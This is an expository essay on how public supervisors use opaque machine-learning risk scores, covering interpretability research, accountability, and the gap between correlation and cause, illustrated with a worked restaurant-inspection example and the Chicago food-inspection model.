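# Causal explanation and accountability for opaque machine learning in public supervisory decisions

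## Supervisory decisions and where machine learning enters them

A public supervisor is a body that checks whether firms or people comply with rules and can act when they do not. Central banks supervise lenders, inspectorates visit kitchens and building sites, tax offices audit returns, and benefit authorities look into claims. Their decisions can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence or an income. Many supervisors now use machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Some of these models are so complex that even their developers cannot trace how they produced a given output, and the output usually rests on patterns in old records rather than on a known cause. Citizens, courts and parliaments still expect reasons they can test and someone who answers for the decision.

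Supervisors' scoring models are usually built by "supervised learning", which means training a model on cases whose outcomes are already recorded. The term is unrelated to the word "supervisor" as used here.

No supervisor can check everyone, and Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper, that even rich countries lack the staff to assess every risky activity at a single financial institution. For the past two decades, the standard response in finance has been risk-based supervision, which means sending most of the staff to where the risk is highest. This works only if supervisors know where that is, and they can use a model that ranks firms by risk to try to find out.

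### One decision, from data to review

A food inspectorate that oversees 10,000 restaurants but has only enough inspectors for 1,000 inspections a year would leave at least nine in ten of them uninspected annually.

The inspectorate keeps a file on every restaurant that records how long it has been open, how many seats it has, how many customers have complained, what earlier inspections found, and whether the owner submitted the yearly hygiene declaration on time. Each of these inputs is a feature. If an inspector has visited, the file also holds the result, either "serious breach found" or "no serious breach found". This result is the label, which the model has to predict. Restaurants that no inspector has visited have no label.

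The inspectorate's data scientists train a model on the inspected cases. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs fit the labels well. The resulting formula may have a few terms or millions. The data scientists then use it to give each of the 10,000 restaurants a risk score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely an inspector is to find a serious breach there. (A tax office might instead train its model to estimate how large the breach would be.) If the scores are accurate, inspectors would find a serious breach at about 40 of every 100 restaurants that score 0.40, but they cannot tell from the scores which 40 or what the breaches would be.

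In the next stage, selection, a supervisor chooses whom to inspect, audit or investigate. The planners sort the restaurants by score and fill most of the year's places from the top, keeping some for urgent complaints. Suppose a noodle bar's owner sent the declaration five weeks late, two customers have complained, and the bar scores 0.40, which puts it on the list. An inspector visits and measures 11°C in a fridge where raw chicken sits above the salad. On that evidence the inspectorate finds that the owner broke the hygiene rules, and then it decides on a sanction, such as a warning, a fine or a temporary closure. The owner can ask the inspectorate to reconsider and can then go to court. An audit office or a parliamentary committee may later ask a broader question, such as why noodle bars get so many visits.

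In this case the score was used only to select the restaurant for inspection. It was not evidence of a breach, since 60 of every 100 restaurants with the same score would pass. The fine rests on the thermometer reading. But selecting a case and proving it are not always so separate. An inspector who has seen a high score may search harder. In a tax or market-abuse case there may be nothing physical to inspect, and the proof can come from the same databases as the score. An investigation can also burden a person well before anyone finds anything, most obviously when the person lives on a benefit.

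### Causes, explanations and reasons

Late paperwork raised the noodle bar's score because, in past inspections, late filers had serious breaches more often. This is a correlation, meaning that the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Late filing would be a cause of breaches if getting owners to file on time, and changing nothing else, led to fewer breaches. It almost certainly would not. Filing on time would not cool a fridge that is at 11°C, and it is more likely that an overstretched owner neglects both the paperwork and the fridge. The pattern may still be good for choosing whom to visit, but it is a poor guide to what the owner should change.

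A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it turns its inputs into an output. This can happen because its details are trade secrets, because the reader lacks the training to understand it, or because it is too complex for even its developers to follow.

An explanation describes how an output or a decision came about, for example that the declaration was late and two customers had complained. A justification gives the reasons why the decision is right or lawful, for example that the inspectorate has the power to visit any restaurant and that it is fair to begin where customers are most likely to fall ill. Either can exist without the other. A full printout of the model's arithmetic would not establish that the inspectorate may lawfully count anonymous complaints, and a sound legal basis for the visit would not explain how the model arrived at 0.40 for the noodle bar.

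### Scoring models and language models

Supervisors use the label "AI" for at least two different tools. A scoring model takes a row of features and returns a number. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes text and returns text, so it can summarize a long bank filing, sort complaints by subject or draft a letter.

The type of system matters to anyone who wants reasons for a decision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes according to what officials and citizens can do with them. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, such as "flag every restaurant with two past breaches". Glass-box systems are trained on data for one task, and an expert can read the rule they learn. The paper's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania,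 which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and whose weights auditors can inspect one by one. Black-box systems are also trained for one task, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the rule they learn. General-purpose systems include language models, and an outside company has usually trained them on broad material before any authority adapts them. Agentic systems go further and carry out chains of actions.

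Whether a scoring model is readable therefore depends on how the supervisor builds it. With a language model, the supervisor typically controls neither the training data nor the design. Language models also write fluent explanations of their own output, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees these explanations match the real basis of the output. Scholars mix these systems up too, and 31% of the influential papers that Rystrøm and colleagues coded used one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another.

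One tool's output can become the other's input. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) describes a prototype for a central bank in the Middle East that reads complaints in Arabic or English, including scanned and handwritten ones, and turns each into a structured record with a short summary. If a supervisor then used the number of those records as a feature in a risk score, any misreading of a complaint would carry over into the score.

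### How far supervisors have gone

The broadest figures come from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Only 20% had moved beyond pilots. In advanced economies, 31% of authorities were scaling up their use of AI, compared with 9% in emerging and developing economies, where regulators more often reported a shortage of money and expertise. Supervision and enforcement were the most common uses. Of the authorities that answered, 31% were piloting or had deployed AI for market surveillance, 27% for anti-money-laundering supervision and 24% for inspection processes. Most of this work was still at the trial stage. Of the 108 authorities that answered about inspection, five had fully deployed a tool and 21 had one in pilot or development. Only 16% were piloting or had deployed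 AI to collect evidence, a step much closer to finding a breach.

Some larger published figures cover supervisory technology of any kind, which can be as simple as a dashboard. Wellington and Resch report that 197 financial authorities in 140 countries had at least one such tool in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. CGAP, a development partnership that promotes access to finance, published a brief called *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*. Its summary gives AI adoption as 85% in advanced economies and 53% in poorer ones, but the body of the brief gives those percentages for supervisory technology of any kind. The brief's figures for AI alone are more informative. In 2025, 30% of 120 authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis, up from 17% a year before. The share using generative AI, the kind that produces text, rose from 8%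 in 2023 to 18% in 2025.

How fast supervisors are adopting AI depends a good deal on which tools one counts. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, 24.2% of supervisory institutions in the trade journal's 2025 benchmark used AI, and a year later only 25.7% of 35 institutions reported no use. Use would have roughly tripled in a year, though the sample is small and its members may have changed. The most common use was summarising. A supervisor whose staff condense documents with a language model counts as a user in such a survey, even if nobody there has ever scored a firm, so the increase is weak evidence about how supervisors choose their targets.

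American enforcement agencies have used scoring for longer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, Karanicolas (2024) takes enforcement to include detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that agencies administer. He cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which was experimenting with automated targeting of facility inspections, similar to the restaurant example. He wrote the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In its recommendation *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the Conference noted that such tools could make decisions cheaper and more consistent, but also raised the concern that they displace human discretion.

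Nobody has a precise count of these enforcement tools. The White House budget office's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 federal AI uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. Those totals aren't limited to enforcement and also include uses such as chatbots and science. Law enforcement is among the most common categories, but FedScoop noted that agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of the entries.

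The Dutch food authority takes part in ICAI's *AI4Oversight Lab*, along with the inspectorates for transport and the environment, for labour, and for education, two universities, and the research organisation TNO. The lab develops methods for deciding where inspectors should go. The head of the transport inspectorate says that it already uses AI for this where it can. Inspectors are scarce and generate little data. The imaginary inspectorate, for example, gains at most 1,000 labels a year. The lab's researchers also worry about a "mirror effect", in which an algorithm reproduces the human biases that shaped its data. *Machine-learning algorithms in regulatory practice* (Lorenz, van Erp and Meijer, 2022), which takes its examples from Dutch agencies, identifies nine challenges for regulators and treats them as more organisational than technical.

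Market supervisors were moving quickly to adopt AI by late 2026. In October Michael Selig, chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The same month Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, raised the prospect of AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, with difficult judgments left to people (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 4 December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. If the Financial Conduct Authority introduces such agents, AI will help assess cases as well as select them.

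### Who has to answer

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a meaning that one could check for, whereas people often use the word to praise any institution that behaves openly and fairly. The actor can be an official or a whole agency. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from a fine or a forced resignation to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody can still expose a failure that parliament then takes up. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise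 the actor is only volunteering information.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If the food inspectorate published its model's code online, it would be more open, but no particular forum would be examining it, and it would face no consequences for what readers found. The model cannot be the actor either, because it has no obligations and cannot face consequences. When the noodle bar's owner goes to court, or a committee summons the minister, officials have to account for conduct that relied on a calculation, and they face three difficulties in doing so.

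People may not understand the model. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute several problems to this opacity: officials cannot easily verify that the model meets legal requirements, citizens lack the means to challenge it, and the available explanations are approximations. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of regulators named opacity among the top risks of AI in finance.

The factors a model relies on may not be causes of what it predicts, even when the model is readable. An official might see that a late declaration adds 0.08 to a restaurant's score without knowing why late filers tend to have warmer fridges, or whether this restaurant's fridges are warmer.

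The supervisor also owes the public reasons for its decisions. The law frames these in terms of powers, rules and facts, and its requirements differ at each stage. Even if everyone understood the model and it was built on well-established causes, an official would still have to show why it was right to act on the score in this case. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that the need to give reasons may partly explain why so few authorities use AI in licensing, where a rejected applicant is likely to press for clear grounds. In the same report, World Bank staff ask that supervisors keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their rationale. An official can keep the final say by signing the letter, but will find it harder to explain the rationale if they cannot find out why the restaurant was on the list.

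## Why developers may not know how a complex model reaches its output

The data scientists who built the food inspectorate's model used a training program to set its numbers. They could print them all and still be unable to tell the noodle bar's owner why the bar scored 0.40.

### What developers choose and what training sets

At the inspectorate, developers first decide which past inspections to use and which features to take from each file. They also choose an objective, a formula that turns the model's mistakes into a single number and can make a missed breach count for more than a wasted visit. Then they choose an architecture, the general form of the calculation, such as 500 small decision trees or a network with four layers. The architecture leaves thousands or even billions of numbers, called parameters, to be filled in.

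An optimisation procedure sets the model's parameters. For a neural network, it starts from random values, runs a batch of past cases through the model and measures the error. It calculates for each parameter whether slightly increasing or decreasing it would reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly in that direction, and repeats with another batch. After many thousands of rounds the error stops falling by much, and the developers end the training.

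The developers can therefore give reasons for the data, the objective and the architecture. If asked why a particular parameter is 0.37, they can only answer that this value worked well in combination with all the others, because nobody gave it a meaning. Pavlidis (2024) notes in *Unlocking the Black Box* that how such a model reaches its answers sometimes baffles its own developers, especially when it is a neural network. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

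### Three trees and eighteen weights

Boosted trees are often used to score records in a table. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions and attaches a number to each end point. In boosting, the program adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A case's score is the sum of the numbers it gets from all the trees. Suppose that the inspectorate's model has only three trees, and that the noodle bar has 24 seats and opened two years ago.

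| Step | Rule | Noodle bar |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Average for all inspected restaurants | 0.20 |
| Tree 1 | Two or more complaints: +0.10. Fewer: −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Tree 2 | Filed late, open under three years: +0.12. Filed late, open longer: +0.03. Filed on time: −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Tree 3 | Under 30 seats, filed late: −0.02. Under 30 seats, filed on time: +0.01. 30 seats or more: 0 | −0.02 |
| Score | | 0.40 |

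Anyone can check this sum, but working out how much the late declaration mattered is harder. Had the owner filed on time, the second tree would have given −0.02 and the third +0.01, for a score of 0.29. Lateness therefore changed the noodle bar's score by 0.11. For an 80-seat restaurant open for ten years, it would change the score by only 0.05. The model contains no single "effect of filing late" that an official could quote, and methods such as Shapley values, which divide a score among the features, need a rule for dividing it.

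The −0.02 in the third tree is even less useful on its own. It corrects for the first two trees, which had set their scores slightly too high, but it looks as if small restaurants that file late are a little safer than others. A realistic model might have 500 trees with up to 64 end points each, or up to 32,000 numbers in total, many of them corrections to earlier corrections. An official could follow the noodle bar through all 500 trees and verify every addition, but would end up with 500 small adjustments that the owner could not use.

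Neural networks can be hard to read even when they are tiny. A network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so only 18 weights connect its units. The network had to output 1 when exactly one of the two inputs was 1. (A supervisor might use such a rule to flag restaurants for which two records disagree.)

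There is more than one way to do this. One person might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another might look for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". To find out which steps the network follows, Méloux and colleagues tried every way of deleting parts of it and found 85 smaller networks that still got every answer right. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings for each smaller network. In total, they found 45,543 explanations for one very small network, most of them incompatible with one another.

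### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* identifies secrecy, lack of training and complexity as three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Burrell traces the complexity to the nature of machine learning and the scale at which people use it. People often call for an authority to publish its algorithm, and whether that would help depends on which of these sources makes the model hard to follow.

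If a model is opaque because a software company will not reveal which features it uses, a contract or a court order can require the company to disclose them. If the inspectorate fears that restaurants would exploit the details, a judge can read them in private.

An owner who cannot read code needs more than disclosure, but disclosure does let the owner hire an expert, and an audit office can keep such experts on its staff. Disclosure does not help with scale and complexity. The inspectorate's data scientists already have the code, the data and all 32,000 numbers, yet they may not know how the model reaches its output. Publishing this material would only put everyone else in the same position.

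In practice these problems occur together, and an authority can easily address the wrong one. It might publish thousands of lines of code in reply to a complaint about a score its own staff cannot explain. It might also blame the model's complexity when the obstacle is a confidentiality clause it agreed to when it bought the software.

### Changing the inside of a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal steps of neural networks. Unlike people who study brains or economies, they can record every activation in a network, change any one of them, and run the network again on the same input. If the output is different, their change caused the difference, because they altered nothing else.

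The crudest way to test what a neuron does is to set its activation to zero and see what the model then gets wrong. Swapping activations between two runs is more informative. Suppose a language model is given "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" and correctly supplies "Anna". In a second sentence Anna is the giver, and the model supplies "Ben". A researcher copies an activation from the second run into the first and lets the model finish. If the model now supplies "Ben", that activation carries information about who is giving the coin to whom.

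Tests like this do not depend on what a language model writes about its own reasons. They require access to the model's weights, so a supervisor that rents a language model over the internet usually cannot run them. They also show only causes inside the model, not whether late paperwork is actually related to warm fridges.

By tracing many such effects, researchers can draw a diagram, called a circuit, of how an input leads to an output. For several years, most of them thought single neurons were the wrong parts to use in a circuit, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, typically a "sparse autoencoder", to re-express the activations as a longer list of cleaner components, and traced circuits through those.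 The resulting explanation is only as good as the second model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the second model may be unnecessary, because neurons described a language model's computation about as concisely as a sparse autoencoder's components did. The paper also introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

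### How much researchers could read by late 2026

Nick Cammarata took this much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the earlier view. He now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

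Cammarata thinks researchers misread many of the odd mixtures. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was picking up a V shape common to both, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Another neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single function.

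His colleagues tested the idea in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) by switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a newer Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron from its description was harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

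Both of those studies come from Goodfire, but researchers elsewhere found something similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution to the output is the same both times, though a researcher who saw only the two texts might think it mixed unrelated concepts. Facts were more spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model got one wrong, although those neurons mostly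 represented related concepts.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that combinations of neurons explain AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, more fully and clearly than single neurons do. That result may not apply to current language models, and Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to the architecture of early image networks.

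Even if Cammarata is right about the parts, explaining one output still takes a lot of work. Suppose that a bank supervisor's language model leaves a large loss out of its summary of a filing. In the slimmed-down model that Tigges and colleagues tested, 320 neurons were still active in each layer for every word or piece of a word, not counting a section of each layer that they left alone. An investigator with a description of each neuron would still have to work out how they combined to drop the loss. The work also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

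Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of models' mechanisms, but has shifted over the past year to work that is useful in practice sooner. That includes investigating why a model behaved badly in a particular incident, which is closer to what a supervisor would need after a faulty summary. All of this research concerns language and image models, so it is of little use if the inspectorate's scores come from boosted trees, which have no neurons to interpret.

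### When several explanations pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 explanations of the tiny network by deleting parts of it. They also tried swapping activations, but this did not settle which explanation is right. They wrote down two candidate procedures for the task, searched the network for activations that could stand for each intermediate step, and checked whether changing a step in the procedure had the same effect as changing the matching activations. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

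When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the deletion method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and large models might behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the final layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

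Incompatible explanations of how a model reached its output can all perform perfectly in tests. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to predict or adjust the model, since any explanation that works will do. It may be a bigger problem for a court, because two expert witnesses could give incompatible accounts and both cite perfect test results.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with causal abstraction, the theory behind tests that match a simple procedure to a network. These tests need a map between the procedure's steps and the network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums of activations, but the theory's definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when researchers allow any map.

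They proved that every procedure that gives the right answers then matches every network that gives the right answers. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer can still lead to every possible output.
- The steps of the procedure fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

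If every layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complex map can perform the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task much like the one with Anna and Ben and a simple procedure that checks the order of the names. With an elaborate map, the procedure matched language models with a score of 100% even when the models were still untrained, with random weights, and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model.

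This last result is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that a test with a simple map does detect something the network learned in training. But researchers who use only linear maps are assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that a map they found would work on new inputs.

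*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several other popular interpretability methods that have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a standard analysis, found "activity" related to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and explicit alternatives to test it against. A court could apply a simple version of this by asking an expert whether the same method would also have produced a plausible explanation of an untrained model.

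### What someone can always answer for

Kroll (2018), however, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. They must have had grounds for that decision, and others can ask what those grounds were, who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets its goals. A responsible organisation keeps records that answer these questions. Kroll calls it malpractice to deploy a system that is inadequate for its purpose and then claim that nobody could have understood it.

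Outsiders can also study what a system does without looking inside it. Kroll gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found, without needing the formula, that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Advertising companies may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but they know whether their systems make money, because they measure it. Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice, since the companies could have built systems that provide it.

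Complexity is a weak excuse for an authority that does not explain its use of a model. The food inspectorate can say why it scores restaurants, why it counts anonymous complaints, and whether its scores have been accurate. If a parliamentary committee asks why noodle bars get so many visits, the inspectorate can compare their scores with what inspectors found there. It can do all this without anyone understanding all 500 trees in the model. Explaining the use of a language model from an outside company is harder because the design records belong to the company. The supervisor can still test the model on its own cases, and it has to answer for its decision to use the model.

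The noodle bar's owner wants to know why the restaurant got its score. The system's purpose and average accuracy don't explain that, because they are the same for all 10,000 restaurants. Kroll doubts that a right to an individual explanation would help much, because it would not give people real understanding of a decision, address unfairness between groups, or change the balance of power. He does mention laws that let people inspect and correct the data about them. Those would help if one of the two complaints had been about the restaurant next door, an error that a test of average accuracy would almost certainly miss.

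Even if the file is correct, the owner may want to know whether the bar is on the list mainly because of the complaints, which seem a fair reason for a visit, or because it is small and new. Design documents and accuracy tests cannot settle that. An official could answer from the table for the three-tree model but would need an approximation for a model with 500 trees. If opacity is a design choice, as Kroll argues, the inspectorate chose a model that its officials cannot read, and it should be able to show how many more breaches that model finds than a readable one would.

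## Why a risk score shows association and not cause

Filing on time would have lowered the noodle bar's score in the three-tree model from 0.40 to 0.29, but it would not have made its fridge any colder. Someone who understood the model perfectly could explain what caused the score, but could not tell from that knowledge alone what causes breaches.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised a notation for this difference. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y among cases in which people observe X. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody intervenes to set X. Suppose Y is a serious breach and X is filing on time. P(Y|X) is then the share of restaurants in breach among those whose owners filed on time. P(Y|do(X)) is the share that would be in breach if the inspectorate made every owner file on time, perhaps by sending staff to fill in the form with them.

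Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 restaurants have overstretched owners. Half of these owners file late, and half of their restaurants are in breach. Of the other 8,000 owners, one in eight files late and one in ten has a restaurant in breach. Within each group, late filers are no more likely to have a restaurant in breach than owners who file on time.

| Owners | Filed late | Of these, in breach | Filed on time | Of these, in breach |
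|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstretched | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Others | 1,000 | 100 | 7,000 | 700 |
| All | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) |

Late filers are twice as likely to be in breach, so a model that uses the filing date will find more breaches than one that ignores it. But if the inspectorate made everyone file on time, 1,800 of the 10,000 restaurants would still be in breach, the same number as before. The breach rate among restaurants that already file on time, P(Y|X), is 15%, while the rate if all of them were made to file on time, P(Y|do(X)), is 18%. Having an overstretched owner is a confounder, a factor that affects both the feature and the outcome, so that the two go together without one causing the other.

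If the inspectorate had recorded which owners were overstretched, its analysts could calculate the 18% without making anyone file on time. They would multiply the breach rate among on-time filers in each group by that group's share of all restaurants, then add the results: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. This works only for confounders that somebody has recorded. No authority records which owners are overstretched, and the analysts cannot tell from the data whether they have missed some other factor.

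More accuracy testing would not show whether a risk score reflects cause or only association. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, explains that developers judge a model by how well it predicts cases they held back from training. Those cases contain the same confounders as the training cases, so an estimate of a causal effect can be wrong in the same way in both. Athey gives the example of hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up. A high price is therefore good evidence that a hotel is nearly full, but a hotel that raised all its prices would not fill more rooms. A model that correctly estimated the effect of a price rise would be worse at predicting how full hotels are on an ordinary day.

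A readable formula does not solve the problem either. Athey notes that when developers leave a factor out of a simple model, the remaining features absorb its relationship with the outcome, as the filing date does here for overstretched owners. Training methods can also distort a feature's weight by design. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which one feature's estimated weight is 1, give or take 0.001, and another's is 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is so uncertain that using it may add more error than it removes, so a program built for prediction may shrink it, even to zero. An auditor would be wrong to read that zero as proof that the feature has no effect.

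### Restaurants that nobody checked

The inspectorate knows whether a restaurant is in breach only if someone chose to visit it, but the table above assumes that it knows this for every restaurant. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and their usual example is bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial, which is one of the things a bail model has to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including financial auditing, policing and child welfare.

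Suppose the inspectorate covers two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 restaurants, of which 10% are in breach. Last year inspectors visited 400 restaurants at random in North and 100 in South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants in breach | 100 | 100 |
| Restaurants visited | 400 | 100 |
| Breaches found | 40 | 10 |
| Breach rate if unvisited restaurants count as compliant | 4% | 1% |
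| Breach rate among visited restaurants | 10% | 10% |

If an analyst counts every restaurant without a recorded breach as compliant, the model will rate restaurants in North as four times as risky, even though the only difference is where the inspectors went. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses such a record as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is 1 if the restaurant is truly in breach and 0 if not, and Z is 1 if somebody checked and 0 if nobody did. An unvisited restaurant therefore gets a 0 even if it is in breach.

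The next round of inspections makes the error harder to notice. If the planners divide 500 visits in proportion to the learned rates, they send inspectors to 400 restaurants in North and 100 in South. The inspectors again find about 40 breaches in North and 10 in South, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones. If the planners instead work down the list from the highest score, all 500 visits go to North and turn up about 50 breaches. A model trained on that year's records would learn rates of 5% for North and 0% for South. South still has 100 restaurants in breach, but nobody will find them unless the inspectorate reserves some visits for restaurants the model did not pick, for example ones chosen at random.

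Leaving the unvisited restaurants out of the training data gives the correct breach rate here, 10% in both districts, but only because the inspectors chose at random. Suppose South's inspectors had instead visited the 100 restaurants with the most complaints and found 30 breaches. The rate among visited restaurants would be 30%, while the other 900 would have 70 breaches, a rate of just under 8%.

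Analysts can correct for this if the recorded features account for who got checked and every kind of case had some chance of a check. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* also needs these two assumptions for its exact estimates. Either assumption can easily fail. An inspector may have visited because of a smell that nobody recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. For instance, if inspectors have never entered a hospital kitchen, reweighting their other visits cannot show what they would have found there.

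### When the label measures the inspector

People record a proxy in place of something they cannot easily measure. The filing date is a proxy for whether the owner is overstretched. The label is also a proxy, since "breach found" stands in for an actual breach, which stands in for the danger of making customers ill. The label misleads when something else affects it, such as the inspector's strictness.

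Chicago is an unusually well-documented case because the city published its model's code and training data. In 2015 the health department began using the model to help schedule routine inspections of more than 15,000 food businesses. The model was a logistic regression, simple enough for an expert to read in full. It adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its developers trained it on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The label was whether the inspector had cited at least one of 14 critical violations, which happened in 14.1% of cases. The developers then simulated the model's use on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, and found that its schedule would have reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average.

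Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, found that the strongest of the model's 16 features described inspectors, not restaurants. The city had grouped the inspectors under six colours to protect their identities. The purple group cited critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and the brown group in 2.4%. A link to the purple group multiplied a restaurant's estimated odds of a critical violation by 4.7, whereas a violation at the previous visit multiplied them by at most about 1.5. In the simulation, the model placed all 99 restaurants last inspected by the purple group among the first 234 visits.

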